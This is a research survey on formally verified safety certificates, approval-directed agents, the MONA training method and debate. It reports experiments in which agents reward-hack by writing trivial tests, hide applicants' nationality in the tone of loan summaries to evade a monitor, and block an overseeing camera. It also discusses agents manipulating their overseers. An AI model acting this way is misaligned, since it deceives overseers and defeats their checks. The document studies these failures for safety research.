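A violation would mean that, from some moment on, the buffer is never full. To prove that this can't happen, the method trains a small network whose output falls at every clock cycle of a violation. In the example, the output is one more than the number of cycles until the buffer is next full, which makes it a long-horizon value function. It counts down 8, 7, 6 and so on while the buffer fills. Since the output has a lowest possible value, it can't fall forever, so a violation can't last forever either. A solver (a program that searches for inputs satisfying a logical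 formula) then looks for any single clock cycle in which the output fails to fall. If there is none, the property is proved for every possible run.

The method completed 180 of 194 verification tasks within five hours each. The better of two commercial tools completed 156, and the two academic tools completed 117 and 57. The networks had hidden layers of only eight and five neurons. The method failed all ten tasks for one design, a video controller, because training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved them all.

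Giacobbe and colleagues start from the observation that checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, but checking took longer than training on 97% of the tasks.

### Certificates made from ordinary value functions

Since 2026 there has been a more direct link between certificates and reinforcement learning. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that under a suitable reward, an ordinary discounted value function yields a certificate. In the simplest case, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a target region where it can stay forever. The value there is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible. The certificate is the difference between this maximum and the value of the current state:

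$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V^{\pi}(s)$$

With γ = 0.9, the value is 10 in the target, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away, so $W$ is 0, 1 and 1.9. $W$ falls with every step towards the target, as a certificate should.

Abate and colleagues tested eight specifications on a 20-by-20 grid where moves sometimes go sideways. For each specification, they compared a policy that meets it with certainty and one that does not. The conditions held for all eight policies that were certain to succeed and failed for the other eight, including one that succeeded 83% of the time. A separate verification program confirmed the probabilities.

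This suggests that a learned critic could also serve as a candidate proof. But the experiments used exact value functions, and Abate and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. A learned critic has errors, and one in the wrong state is enough to violate the conditions. The check would then reject the critic, which is much better than trusting it by mistake.

### How far the methods reach

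The results from 2025 and 2026 are large improvements over earlier methods, but on small systems. Li and colleagues train a controller together with its Lyapunov function. They simulate each path for only a short time, as little as 0.01 seconds, and use the function's own estimate for the rest. Their regions of guaranteed stability are 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. On the systems they could verify formally, the check ran 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a traditional solver.

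In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) build the verifier into the training. Their method divides the state space into cells and computes the worst possible violation in each. Once these violations total zero, the certificate is valid and needs no further check. They measured the computation required on a random process whose structure stays the same as dimensions (the numbers needed to describe its state) are added. Each run had to prove a success probability of 95%.

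| State dimensions | Average time | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 seconds | 607 |
| 3 | 11 minutes | 7,319 |
| 4 | 71 minutes | 61,228 |
| 5 | 32 hours | 342,208 |

Kong and colleagues compared their method with the one from *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024), which ran out of memory at three dimensions. They also trained a controller and a certificate together for a three-dimensional model of a tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight. The run took about 23 hours.

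For ten dimensions, they checked a million sampled states instead of the full state space, which took about a minute and a half. With very high confidence, the conditions fail in at most 0.013% of the sampled region. The bound on the success probability follows only if the conditions hold throughout that region.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes scaling to very large systems as a fundamental challenge, because the computation its verifier needs also grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Its certificates are attractive for an agent that should not plan far ahead, because a control Lyapunov function only requires that in every state *some* available action lowers the value. An agent could look one step ahead, discard the actions that don't lower the value, and choose freely among the rest.

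### What a certificate assumes

A verified certificate proves that a stated property holds in a model for every state in a given region. Within these limits it is unusually robust to the optimizer's curse, in which an agent searching for the best option tends to choose one whose value has been overestimated. A verified bound doesn't overestimate the value of any state in the region, so the agent can't find such an error however hard it searches.

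The model can still be wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a competition benchmark on the stability of a flying quadrotor. The benchmark uses a small neural network in place of the quadrotor's equations of motion, so a proof applies to that network and only indirectly to the quadrotor.

A small error of this kind can turn a permanent guarantee into a temporary one. Suppose the function starting at 1 actually rises by an expected 1% per step. The same proof then limits the chance of reaching 100 within $t$ steps to $1.01^t/100$, which is 2.7% after 100 steps. After 463 steps, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The margin $\varepsilon$ in a reach-avoid certificate absorbs any error in the expected change smaller than $\varepsilon$.

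The property being proved can also be the wrong one. In the alarm example, an agent that mutes the alarm satisfies "no alarm sounds from the second day on", and a certificate would prove that it does. A better specification often requires a more detailed model of the world. "The fault is gone by the third day" rules out muting, but proving it requires a model of the fault as well as the alarm.

### The proposal for advanced AI

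*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and others, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems in general, through a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification. Where possible, it should over-approximate them, allowing for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't.

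Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for the cases that matter most. The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal and names Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the most substantive critiques. The post says the approach suits AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how one would over-approximate human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it. A model that allows for every possible human reaction would be sound, but hardly any conversation would be provably safe under it. Another commenter called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible.

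Proponents reply that the approach demands less than critics suppose. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states that the world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will work. Agustín Martínez-Suñé, who also worked on the 2026 result on value functions, objects to the claim that the approach promises a failure rate of zero. He points out that the specification can itself involve probabilities of harm, and that the aim is a quantifiable guarantee.

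His reply addresses the charge of perfectionism but not the doubt about the world model, since proving that the risk is below 1% requires a sound model just as much as proving that it is zero. The point about completeness is stronger for narrow properties. For example, proving that a program never reads outside its own memory doesn't require modeling its users.

The work required for verification is another obstacle. A general-purpose agent's state can't be described with five numbers, and no published certificate covers anything close to such an agent. Some proponents expect AI systems to write most of the models and proofs. That would make candidates easier to produce, but people would still have to decide whether the model and the specification are right. The hardware results are more encouraging, because a solver can reason about enormous numbers of bit patterns without dividing them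 into cells. A chip's design file is also an exact model of its logic, though not of heat or manufacturing faults. One commenter who agreed with much of the criticism still thought the plan worth salvaging for software security, where the code also supplies most of the model.

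## The argument from incentives: an overseer's judgement in place of the agent's planning

People can't describe most of what they want from an assistant precisely enough to prove anything about it, but they can often tell whether a proposed action looks sensible. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent built around that ability.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this approval-directed behaviour. A goal-directed Arthur would instead take the action that leads to the best outcome by some fixed standard.

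An approval-directed Arthur only acts on ideas that look good to both him and his overseer, Hugh. If he plays chess, he makes the moves Hugh considers good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano accepted this limitation because he expected such an agent's mistakes to be milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur just does a sloppy job, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it.

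Rating an action can also take less knowledge than rating an outcome. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. Hugh can guide Arthur's choice by working out which box is more likely to contain it, given what Arthur knows, without finding out which one does.

The ratings have to reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur gives a bridge a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives across, because driving is 99% likely to be the best action. If Hugh would instead rate driving onto a collapsing bridge −1,000, the expected rating for driving falls to about −9 and Arthur doesn't cross.

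It also matters whether the current or the future Hugh does the rating. An agent that maximizes its future ratings can gain by brainwashing the person who gives them. The 2026 post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* discusses Abram Demski's point that an approval-directed agent uses the current human to evaluate its plans. The current Hugh gives a low score to a plan to brainwash him, even if the brainwashed Hugh would be delighted with it.

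Demski also named two difficulties. No person can rate the billions of plans an agent might consider, so a learned model has to stand in for Hugh, and its ratings may differ from his. Hugh also can't rate what he doesn't understand, such as a step in inventing some future nanotechnology.

Manipulation can also return if Arthur searches widely enough, because he may find an action whose description alone would brainwash Hugh into approving of it. Christiano answers that Hugh should be smarter than the process that generates the actions, but this is a demanding requirement for a human overseer.

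### The MONA objective

Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). In each state $s_i$, the agent learns to pick the action with the highest sum of two rewards:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \,\right]$$

The instantaneous reward $r^I$ is whatever reward the task gives at that step, which is often zero until the end. The overseer can produce the approval $r^A$ in many ways, as long as the approval doesn't depend on observing what the action led to.

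A variant allows some direct planning. With a horizon of $M$ further steps, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j) \;+\; r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})\right]$$

It counts the rewards of the present step and the next $M$ steps at nearly full weight, then adds the overseer's approval of the action after that. Lowering the discount factor would also shorten the agent's foresight, but only gradually, and it would give less weight to near-term rewards too.

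Rewards beyond the cut-off still have some indirect influence on the agent. Its action today depends partly on what it will do tomorrow, and training has shaped tomorrow's action with rewards that lie beyond today's horizon. Farquhar and colleagues say this effect is hard to predict, but think it is probably more benign than optimizing for those rewards directly.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

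The main theoretical result uses a *causal influence diagram*, a drawing in which points stand for the agent's decision, the states of the world and the rewards, and arrows show what influences what. An agent has a *control incentive* on a point if it could get more reward by controlling that point directly. According to an earlier theorem, the diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the point to a reward the agent is optimizing.

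For ordinary reinforcement learning, these paths run all the way to the end of the episode. If $s_i$ is the situation the action $a_i$ directly affects, there is a path to every later reward $r_j$:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the rewards $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ count for $a_i$, so the paths stop at $s_i$. The agent has no incentive to control anything later, such as a camera that will monitor it five steps from now.

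The agent still has an incentive to influence the present approval. It gains from making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well, whether or not that is true. But it gains nothing by preparing a deception that would only raise later ratings.

The theorem assumes that the diagram has no arrow from later states to the present approval. If the overseer rates the action after seeing what happens, that arrow exists, and the incentive to control later states returns. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes the extreme case as simply recreating ordinary reinforcement learning.

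An agent could also still carry out a multi-step hack by accident. The first move might earn high approval for an unrelated reason, and the rest of the hack might be short enough to fit within the agent's horizon. Farquhar and colleagues concede this, but add that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than optimizing for one, because long strategies that only look good are hard to find.

### How well a short-sighted agent can perform

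Farquhar and colleagues prove that a short-sighted agent behaves optimally if the overseer's approval equals the value function of the best policy, as the Bellman equation implies. But "optimally" here means maximizing the measured reward, so an overseer who met this condition would approve of muting the alarm in the maintenance example.

The other result is more realistic. Suppose the approval is an expert's value function, meaning the return the expert would get by taking over after the agent's action. The trained agent then does at least as well as the expert from every state. If the agent chooses one action and the expert does everything else, the return is at least as high as if the expert acted alone, because the agent could have chosen the expert's action. The same holds for each later action, so replacing the expert's actions with the agent's one at a time never lowers the return.

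Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a one-step improvement on the expert, whereas imitation would be a zero-step improvement. This is why they think MONA could produce agents with superhuman abilities. But the proof assumes exact approvals. If the approvals are off by up to $e$, the agent can fall short of the expert by up to $2e/(1-\gamma)$, because its mistakes add up like those of an agent that searches with an imperfect value estimate.

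One would expect the measured return to rise with the horizon, and it usually does. But the paper includes a three-step task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards that produce these totals are easy to find:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

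The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path, while the two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower one. A three-step agent takes the upper path again. So one can't prove in general that a longer horizon improves performance but reduces safety, although Farquhar and colleagues still consider it a good rule of thumb.

### Turning approval into reward

In 2020, before MONA existed, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that training agents on approval makes reinforcement learning much harder and has no clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, later a member of the MONA team, replied at length. Much of their exchange is about Ngo's algebra, which shows that for every approval function, some reward function leads an ordinary far-sighted agent to behave the same way.

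Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval of action $a$ in state $s$. The aim is to find a reward $R$ for which $M$ is the optimal action-value function. Such a function has to satisfy the Bellman equation

$$M(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Solving for $R$ gives

$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

To check this, add up the discounted rewards of a long run. Most of the terms cancel, provided approvals have some upper and lower limit, and what remains is

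$$M(s_0,a_0) \;-\; \sum_{t\ge 1} \gamma^t \left[\max_{a'} M(s_t,a') - M(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The terms in brackets are never negative, and they are zero if the agent always takes the most approved action. So the far-sighted agent does best by taking the most approved action at every step, just as the short-sighted agent does.

To see what the subtraction does, suppose an agent has two actions to take and γ is 1. It can start with A, which has an approval of 5 and leads to a state where the best action has an approval of 1. Or it can start with B, which has an approval of 4 and leads to a state where the best action has an approval of 8.

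| First action | Approval now | Best approval next | Sum of approvals | Converted reward now | Total converted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 12 | −4 | 4 |

A short-sighted agent takes A, but a far-sighted agent that adds up approvals takes B, because B leads to a place where approval is easy to get. The converted reward subtracts that advantage as soon as the agent chooses B, so the far-sighted agent takes A too. By the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, this reward has the same effect as a penalty at every step equal to the difference in approval between the most approved action and the chosen one.

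Ngo's algebra is correct, and it confirms in general, as the alarm example suggested, that a short horizon is not safe in itself. But we can learn little from the equivalence about the rewards people use in practice, because one can construct a reward function that makes any given behaviour optimal, even random behaviour. A reward of one point per berry, for example, includes no penalty for falling short of an overseer's judgement.

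Shah replied that anyone who already has approvals has no reason to convert them. An approval already shows which action was good, and an agent given the converted reward has to work this out again. Ngo agreed that after this trivial conversion, short-sighted training would work better. Computing the converted reward also requires an approval for every action available in the next state, which is impractical if the actions are paragraphs of text.

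The equivalence fails altogether if the agent can interfere with its own training. A far-sighted agent that finds a way to raise its feedback at some later step has a strong incentive to reach that step, while a short-sighted agent does not. Ngo granted this but didn't think it mattered much in practice, because with basic precautions an agent would hardly ever tamper with its training by accident, and an agent that tampers on purpose already has the intentions people wanted to prevent.

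### Who predicts the consequences

Ngo's practical objection was that approval leaves the hardest part to the human. When an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can give no reward until the reply arrives, but an overseer who gives approval has to judge the email before anyone has answered it. AlphaGo's designers only had to specify who wins. To use approval, they would have had to understand the advantages of each move, which Ngo thought would have delayed the program by years or decades.

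Shah didn't dispute the burden, but he argued that someone has to predict distant consequences anyway, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action. He thought people shouldn't leave this to an agent whose idea of a good outcome they don't trust. He also suggested that an overseer could watch a whole episode and then rate each action in it. Ngo thought this would give up the safety benefit, because if the agent's first ten actions manipulate the overseer into strongly approving of the eleventh state, she will give credit to all ten, as ordinary training would. Shah accepted that someone worried about manipulation over $N$ steps shouldn't let the agent take $N$ steps before rating its actions.

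Ngo and Shah agreed that they differed over how an overseer judges actions. Ngo expected an overseer to imagine an action's results and decide how good they are, in which case the overseer might as well look at the real results. Shah thought that people judge mostly by habit and learned rules, and work out consequences only when they face something new. For example, most people reject killing one patient to save five with his organs, and Shah doubted that they reach this view by comparing outcomes. He conceded that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to judge by consequences, but he hoped overseers would be more intelligent than the agents they train.

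So approval does move the work of prediction to the overseer, but it also brings in her understanding of the task. In the maintenance example, her estimate helped only because she and the agent had different ideas of what the alarm was for.

### Errors in approval and errors in reward

Shah's main argument for approval was that small errors in a reward can give an agent an incentive to do something catastrophic, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to go around in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race. A person rating its moves one by one wouldn't have approved of the circles, but Shah admitted that a person giving rewards by hand would probably have stopped them too. So part of his claim is just that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

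The argument also concerns how errors spread. A far-sighted agent is drawn to the few states where its reward is wrong, while a wrong approval affects only the agent's choice in its current situation. If an overseer misjudges one situation in a thousand, and the agent has no reason to seek out those situations, the agent goes wrong about once in a thousand steps.

Ngo objected that the errors aren't scattered like that. All the approvals come from one overseer, so a small flaw in her judgement can distort thousands of ratings in the same direction. Filan put one of Ngo's examples to Lindner, in which an AI writes a book and submits it a paragraph at a time. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, which includes propaganda in favour of AI. She approves the first paragraph, perhaps because the imagined propaganda wins her over, or perhaps just because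 she sees that the book will sell.

Ngo doubted that the overseer's picture of the book would be too vague for the propaganda to work. An overseer who trains an agent to build rockets has to foresee which nuts and bolts the rocket will need months later. If she can predict in that much detail, she can probably also predict a manipulative text well enough to fall for it.

Lindner agreed that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find it, because training improves an agent in small local steps and each step has to earn approval on its own. Filan replied with a deliberately far-fetched story in which an AI makes chemicals, one of which is mildly intoxicating. The overseer imagines herself trying it, feeling good and giving it a thumbs-up, so she gives it one now. Slightly more intoxicating chemicals then get slightly more approval, and training reaches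 the hack in small steps. Lindner had no answer within the story, and said that the future reward was leaking into the approval.

Filan concluded that the danger lies in a "middle zone of knowledge", where the overseer can foresee an action's good result but not the bad way it comes about. For instance, an AI might set up a company that will clearly make money by means she can't trace. An overseer who doesn't see that an action prepares a hack has no reason to reward it, and one who understands the hack will disapprove. Lindner considered the middle zone less likely than either of these safe cases, but he agreed that a prediction market could end up there if some of its traders spot the hack. An overseer who gets better at forecasting results, without getting better at understanding how they come about, may therefore become less safe.

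I found no one on either side who has measured how often overseers are in this zone. Shah's claim seems right for scattered mistakes but doubtful for shared ones, which an agent under strong optimization pressure is likely to find.

### Short-sighted training and far-sighted thinking

Ngo and Shah agreed that an agent trained short-sightedly may still think far ahead. If the overseer approves of actions that will pay off in a year, an agent that can think a year ahead will be better at predicting her approval. Language models show a mild form of this, since training them to predict one word at a time produces coherent paragraphs.

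MONA changes which behaviour the training reinforces. An agent might understand how to disable a camera and what it could do afterwards, but the later reward never strengthens its tendency to do so. MONA removes only one source of bad long-range plans. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent could still pursue hacks for other reasons, for example if its developers have given it a "character" that inclines it to.

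### The price, and Move 37

The overseer's understanding limits what an agent trained with MONA can learn, so such an agent would probably never find AlphaGo's Move 37. Because the agent takes the action with the highest approval, experts would have to rate Move 37 above every ordinary move, not merely tolerate it.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that Move 37 is a good example. Lee Sedol was away from the board when AlphaGo played it. When he came back, he thought about it for a long time rather than treating it as a blunder, and the commentators found it unusual but seemed to half understand it. Filan guesses that a strong amateur's value function would have rated the move poorly, but a top professional's in 2016 might have rated it highly.

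He finds some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered more convincing. They look bad even after some thought, and a person sees their point only after playing out about ten more moves. Ten moves is still a small part of a game of around 200, so an overseer who could explore the position for a while might come to approve of the opening moves.

Lindner takes a similar view of research. He finds it far easier to recognize a good proposal than to come up with one, so an agent trained on his approval could become a much better researcher than he is. He doesn't claim it would match what ordinary training might achieve with a correct reward.

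Whether MONA is worth its drawbacks depends on how far people can trust the reward. In Go, where the reward is reliable, it would bring no benefit. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They expected their advice to change once people could no longer count on noticing or patching a reward hack before it did serious harm.

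### Amplification

Christiano proposes to reduce this drawback by making the overseer stronger along with the agent. In *iterated amplification*, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes it, people build a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. A person who can't judge a plan for a new power station might ask several copies of the current AI about its cost, its safety and its effect on the grid, and then use their answers to rate the plan. Training on these ratings produces a better AI, whose copies help with harder questions in the next round.

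AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, improved in a similar way. The online comment *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* contrasts the move AlphaZero's network suggests immediately with the move it would choose after a long search. The second move is usually better, so the network can be trained on it. In the same way, a person with many AI assistants and plenty of time can train an agent that has to answer quickly. The agent may then surpass any unaided human, as long as it doesn't surpass the person and the assistants together.

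AlphaZero's search, however, relies on the exact rules of the game. People who split up a question about a power station have no such rules, and a wrong answer to one low-level subquestion can affect every answer that depends on it. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* doubts that these methods would work very well or lead to superintelligence, but still considers approval-direction worth saving. It looks to human pride for another approach. Someone who admires an honest person may refuse to deceive them, even when the deception would succeed, because he imagines that person being appalled by the plan. A commenter asked what would correct this imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good, and the author says he has no full plan.

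### Debate

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Shah pointed out that debate also strengthens the overseer, because the judge and one debater together oversee the other. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge hears no opponent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and consultancy with 507 human participants. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

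About half of the rise in accuracy could come from debate merely making people doubt a false belief, since guessing between two answers is right 50% of the time. Combining several judges by a weighted vote did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges benefited less reliably. When they started without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. This matters for approval because training needs far more ratings than people can give, so weaker AI models would have to provide most of them.

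*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives more evidence on when debate helps an AI judge. In its version of debate, a stronger model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. It made no difference in the other two pairs.

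In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. This helps an overseer more than rejecting fewer correct solutions would, because rejecting a correct solution only slows the agent down, while approving a wrong one teaches it something bad.

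Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. Theorists have also studied arguments whose errors are too tangled for a judge to find. Carro and colleagues cite a protocol that Brown-Cohen and others designed in 2025 to limit this problem, and a 2026 analysis by Voudouris and others showing that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win.

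Results from training with debate are recent and mixed. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and others provided the first evidence, in 2026, that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's ratings. Wells and others found in the same year that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

In the experiments by Carro's and Elasky's teams, judges decided whether a statement or a solution was correct. Approval requires a judgement about the future, and the judge has much less to check. Ngo expected that letting the judge see what an agent's actions had led to would greatly improve debates about what the agent should do. The judge would be better informed, but approval would then depend on outcomes, which would again give the agent a reason to control them.

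## Training experiments: approval given before or after the consequences are known

An overseer can rate an action before seeing any consequences, after watching a simulation of them, or after seeing the real result. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval along this range, roughly from safest to least safe. They expect that the more approval depends on outcomes, the more measured reward an agent will earn and the harder its strategies will be to understand. Their experiments cover only parts of the range, and they leave a full comparison to future work.

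### Six ways to construct approval

The maintenance agent that can mute its alarm shows how the six differ.

1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself, and approves of an action if it would help her do so. Muting the alarm doesn't help her repair the machine, so it gets a low rating. This is one of the safest options but also the most restrictive, because she can only approve of plans that she could carry out.
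2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. She can now approve of a plan that is beyond her own abilities, as long as she sees why this step helps. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
3. The overseer delegates the prediction to someone better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market. They may correctly foresee quiet days without mentioning that the fault is still there, and she then approves of muting without knowing why it scores well.
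4. The overseer finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in the real environment, and uses the reward she gets as the approval. If she takes over after the agent has muted the alarm, she may report three quiet days in good faith, so muting gets a high rating.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. With a perfect simulator, its incentives are much the same as in ordinary training. With an imperfect one, it at least has no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
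6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer calculates the approval from the final reward just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. No safety benefit remains.

From item 4 on, the approval includes an actual result, so an action can raise its own rating in ways the overseer never notices. Whichever method she uses, she can also ask the agent to explain its action first. This doesn't change the reasoning behind MONA, but it gives the agent another way to mislead her within a single step.

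### Test-driven coding

In the first of the three published experiments, an agent helps to define its own test. The agent, a 2024 Google language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a short Python problem and writes ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output. It then writes a program, whose score is the fraction of those tests it passes. A separate, unchanging copy of the model scores the tests for valid inputs and correct outputs, but not for whether they cover the problem.

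Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty good tests that the agent never saw. They also told the agent that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because the model was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have taught it nothing new. They acknowledge that this prompt affects learning in subtle ways.

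Both kinds of training used the same rewards but credited them differently. Ordinary training credited the test-writing step with both the tests' score and the program's score. For MONA, the researchers cut each recorded episode into single steps, so the test-writing step received credit only for the tests' score. This score acts as the approval, and it belongs to item 2 because the scoring model judges the tests without seeing the program they lead to.

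After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to write a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word. The ordinarily trained agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

After about 500 steps, the ordinarily trained agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested one list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the input unchanged. For the same problem, the MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function. The ordinarily trained agent later settled on programs that always return the same value.

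The researchers ran each method ten times. Ordinary training produced more measured reward, while MONA did better on the hidden tests. Both agents tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

Two details of the rewards help explain the size of the effect. Programs lose 0.002 points per character, usually between 0.2 and 1 point in total. Passing every test earns only 1 point, so the agent gains a lot from tests that a very short program can pass. The approval also gives ten copies of one correct test the same score as ten varied tests, so the MONA agent had no incentive either to write varied tests or to stop writing them. An agent that wrote narrow tests from the start would probably have kept doing so under this approval.

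MONA also does not prevent a simpler hack. In the second step, the agent could write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the stored answers. This hack takes only one step, so someone has to catch it by other means.

### Loan decisions and hidden nationality

The loan experiment tests whether an agent can pass itself information that a monitor is supposed to keep out. The researchers generated loan applications and labelled each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses. They then reversed 30% of the labels at random and made every applicant with a final "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English, so cash flow predicts the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that relies on cash flow can average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

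The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarizes the application without mentioning nationality, then decides from the summary alone. A second copy of the model checks the summary for direct or indirect references to nationality and can deduct up to 1 point. This penalty serves as the approval in the main runs, so those runs also belong to item 2.

In five runs of each method, the MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinarily trained agent scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize in either. The researchers then swapped the nationality in each application and left everything else, including the label, unchanged. The ordinarily trained agent's score fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent's score hardly changed.

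The ordinarily trained agent hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, a Welsh teacher earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. The agent wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but warned that an English teacher with identical figures had very little disposable income. A person reading only one of these summaries might see nothing wrong with it.

It is less obvious that this is a multi-step hack, since a gloomy summary would lead almost any reader to refuse the loan. To test whether it is, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to a frozen model, a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash with no training in the experiment, and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, so the hack needed little coordination between the steps. Later the agent did much better, and the researchers conclude that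 it had learned to decode its own summaries. This comparison isn't conclusive on its own, because the MONA agent also had a large advantage over the frozen model, having learned to make better decisions from neutral summaries. The swapped nationalities distinguish the two agents.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained agent still didn't mention it and still hid it in the tone. Their explanation is that the model already tended to avoid the topic before this training, so it hardly ever mentioned nationality openly and got the reward. The penalty therefore probably didn't teach the agent to hide nationality.

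They recommend that developers who use a monitor's score as a training reward avoid full-episode training unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. They imagine, for example, an agent that discovers it can make money with ransomware and learns to compress the malicious code so that a scanner misses it. But the reversed run suggests that leaving the monitor out of the reward wouldn't always help, because a model can hide its reasoning simply from habits it already had.

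### The camera grid, with noisy approval and longer horizons

Two steps are very few for a test of long-range planning, so the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses the block-pushing grid with the camera. In most runs the grid has 16 squares and two boxes, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The researchers also define an ideal reward, never given to the agent, which subtracts a point for every box after the first.

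To simulate an overseer, the researchers calculated the best policy for the ideal reward and used its value function as approval. This comes closest to item 1, because it rates a move by how well a trusted policy could continue from there. It is a very favourable case, since this overseer knows exactly which behaviour is right. An agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box and stopped. As they lengthened the horizon, more and more agents blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes.

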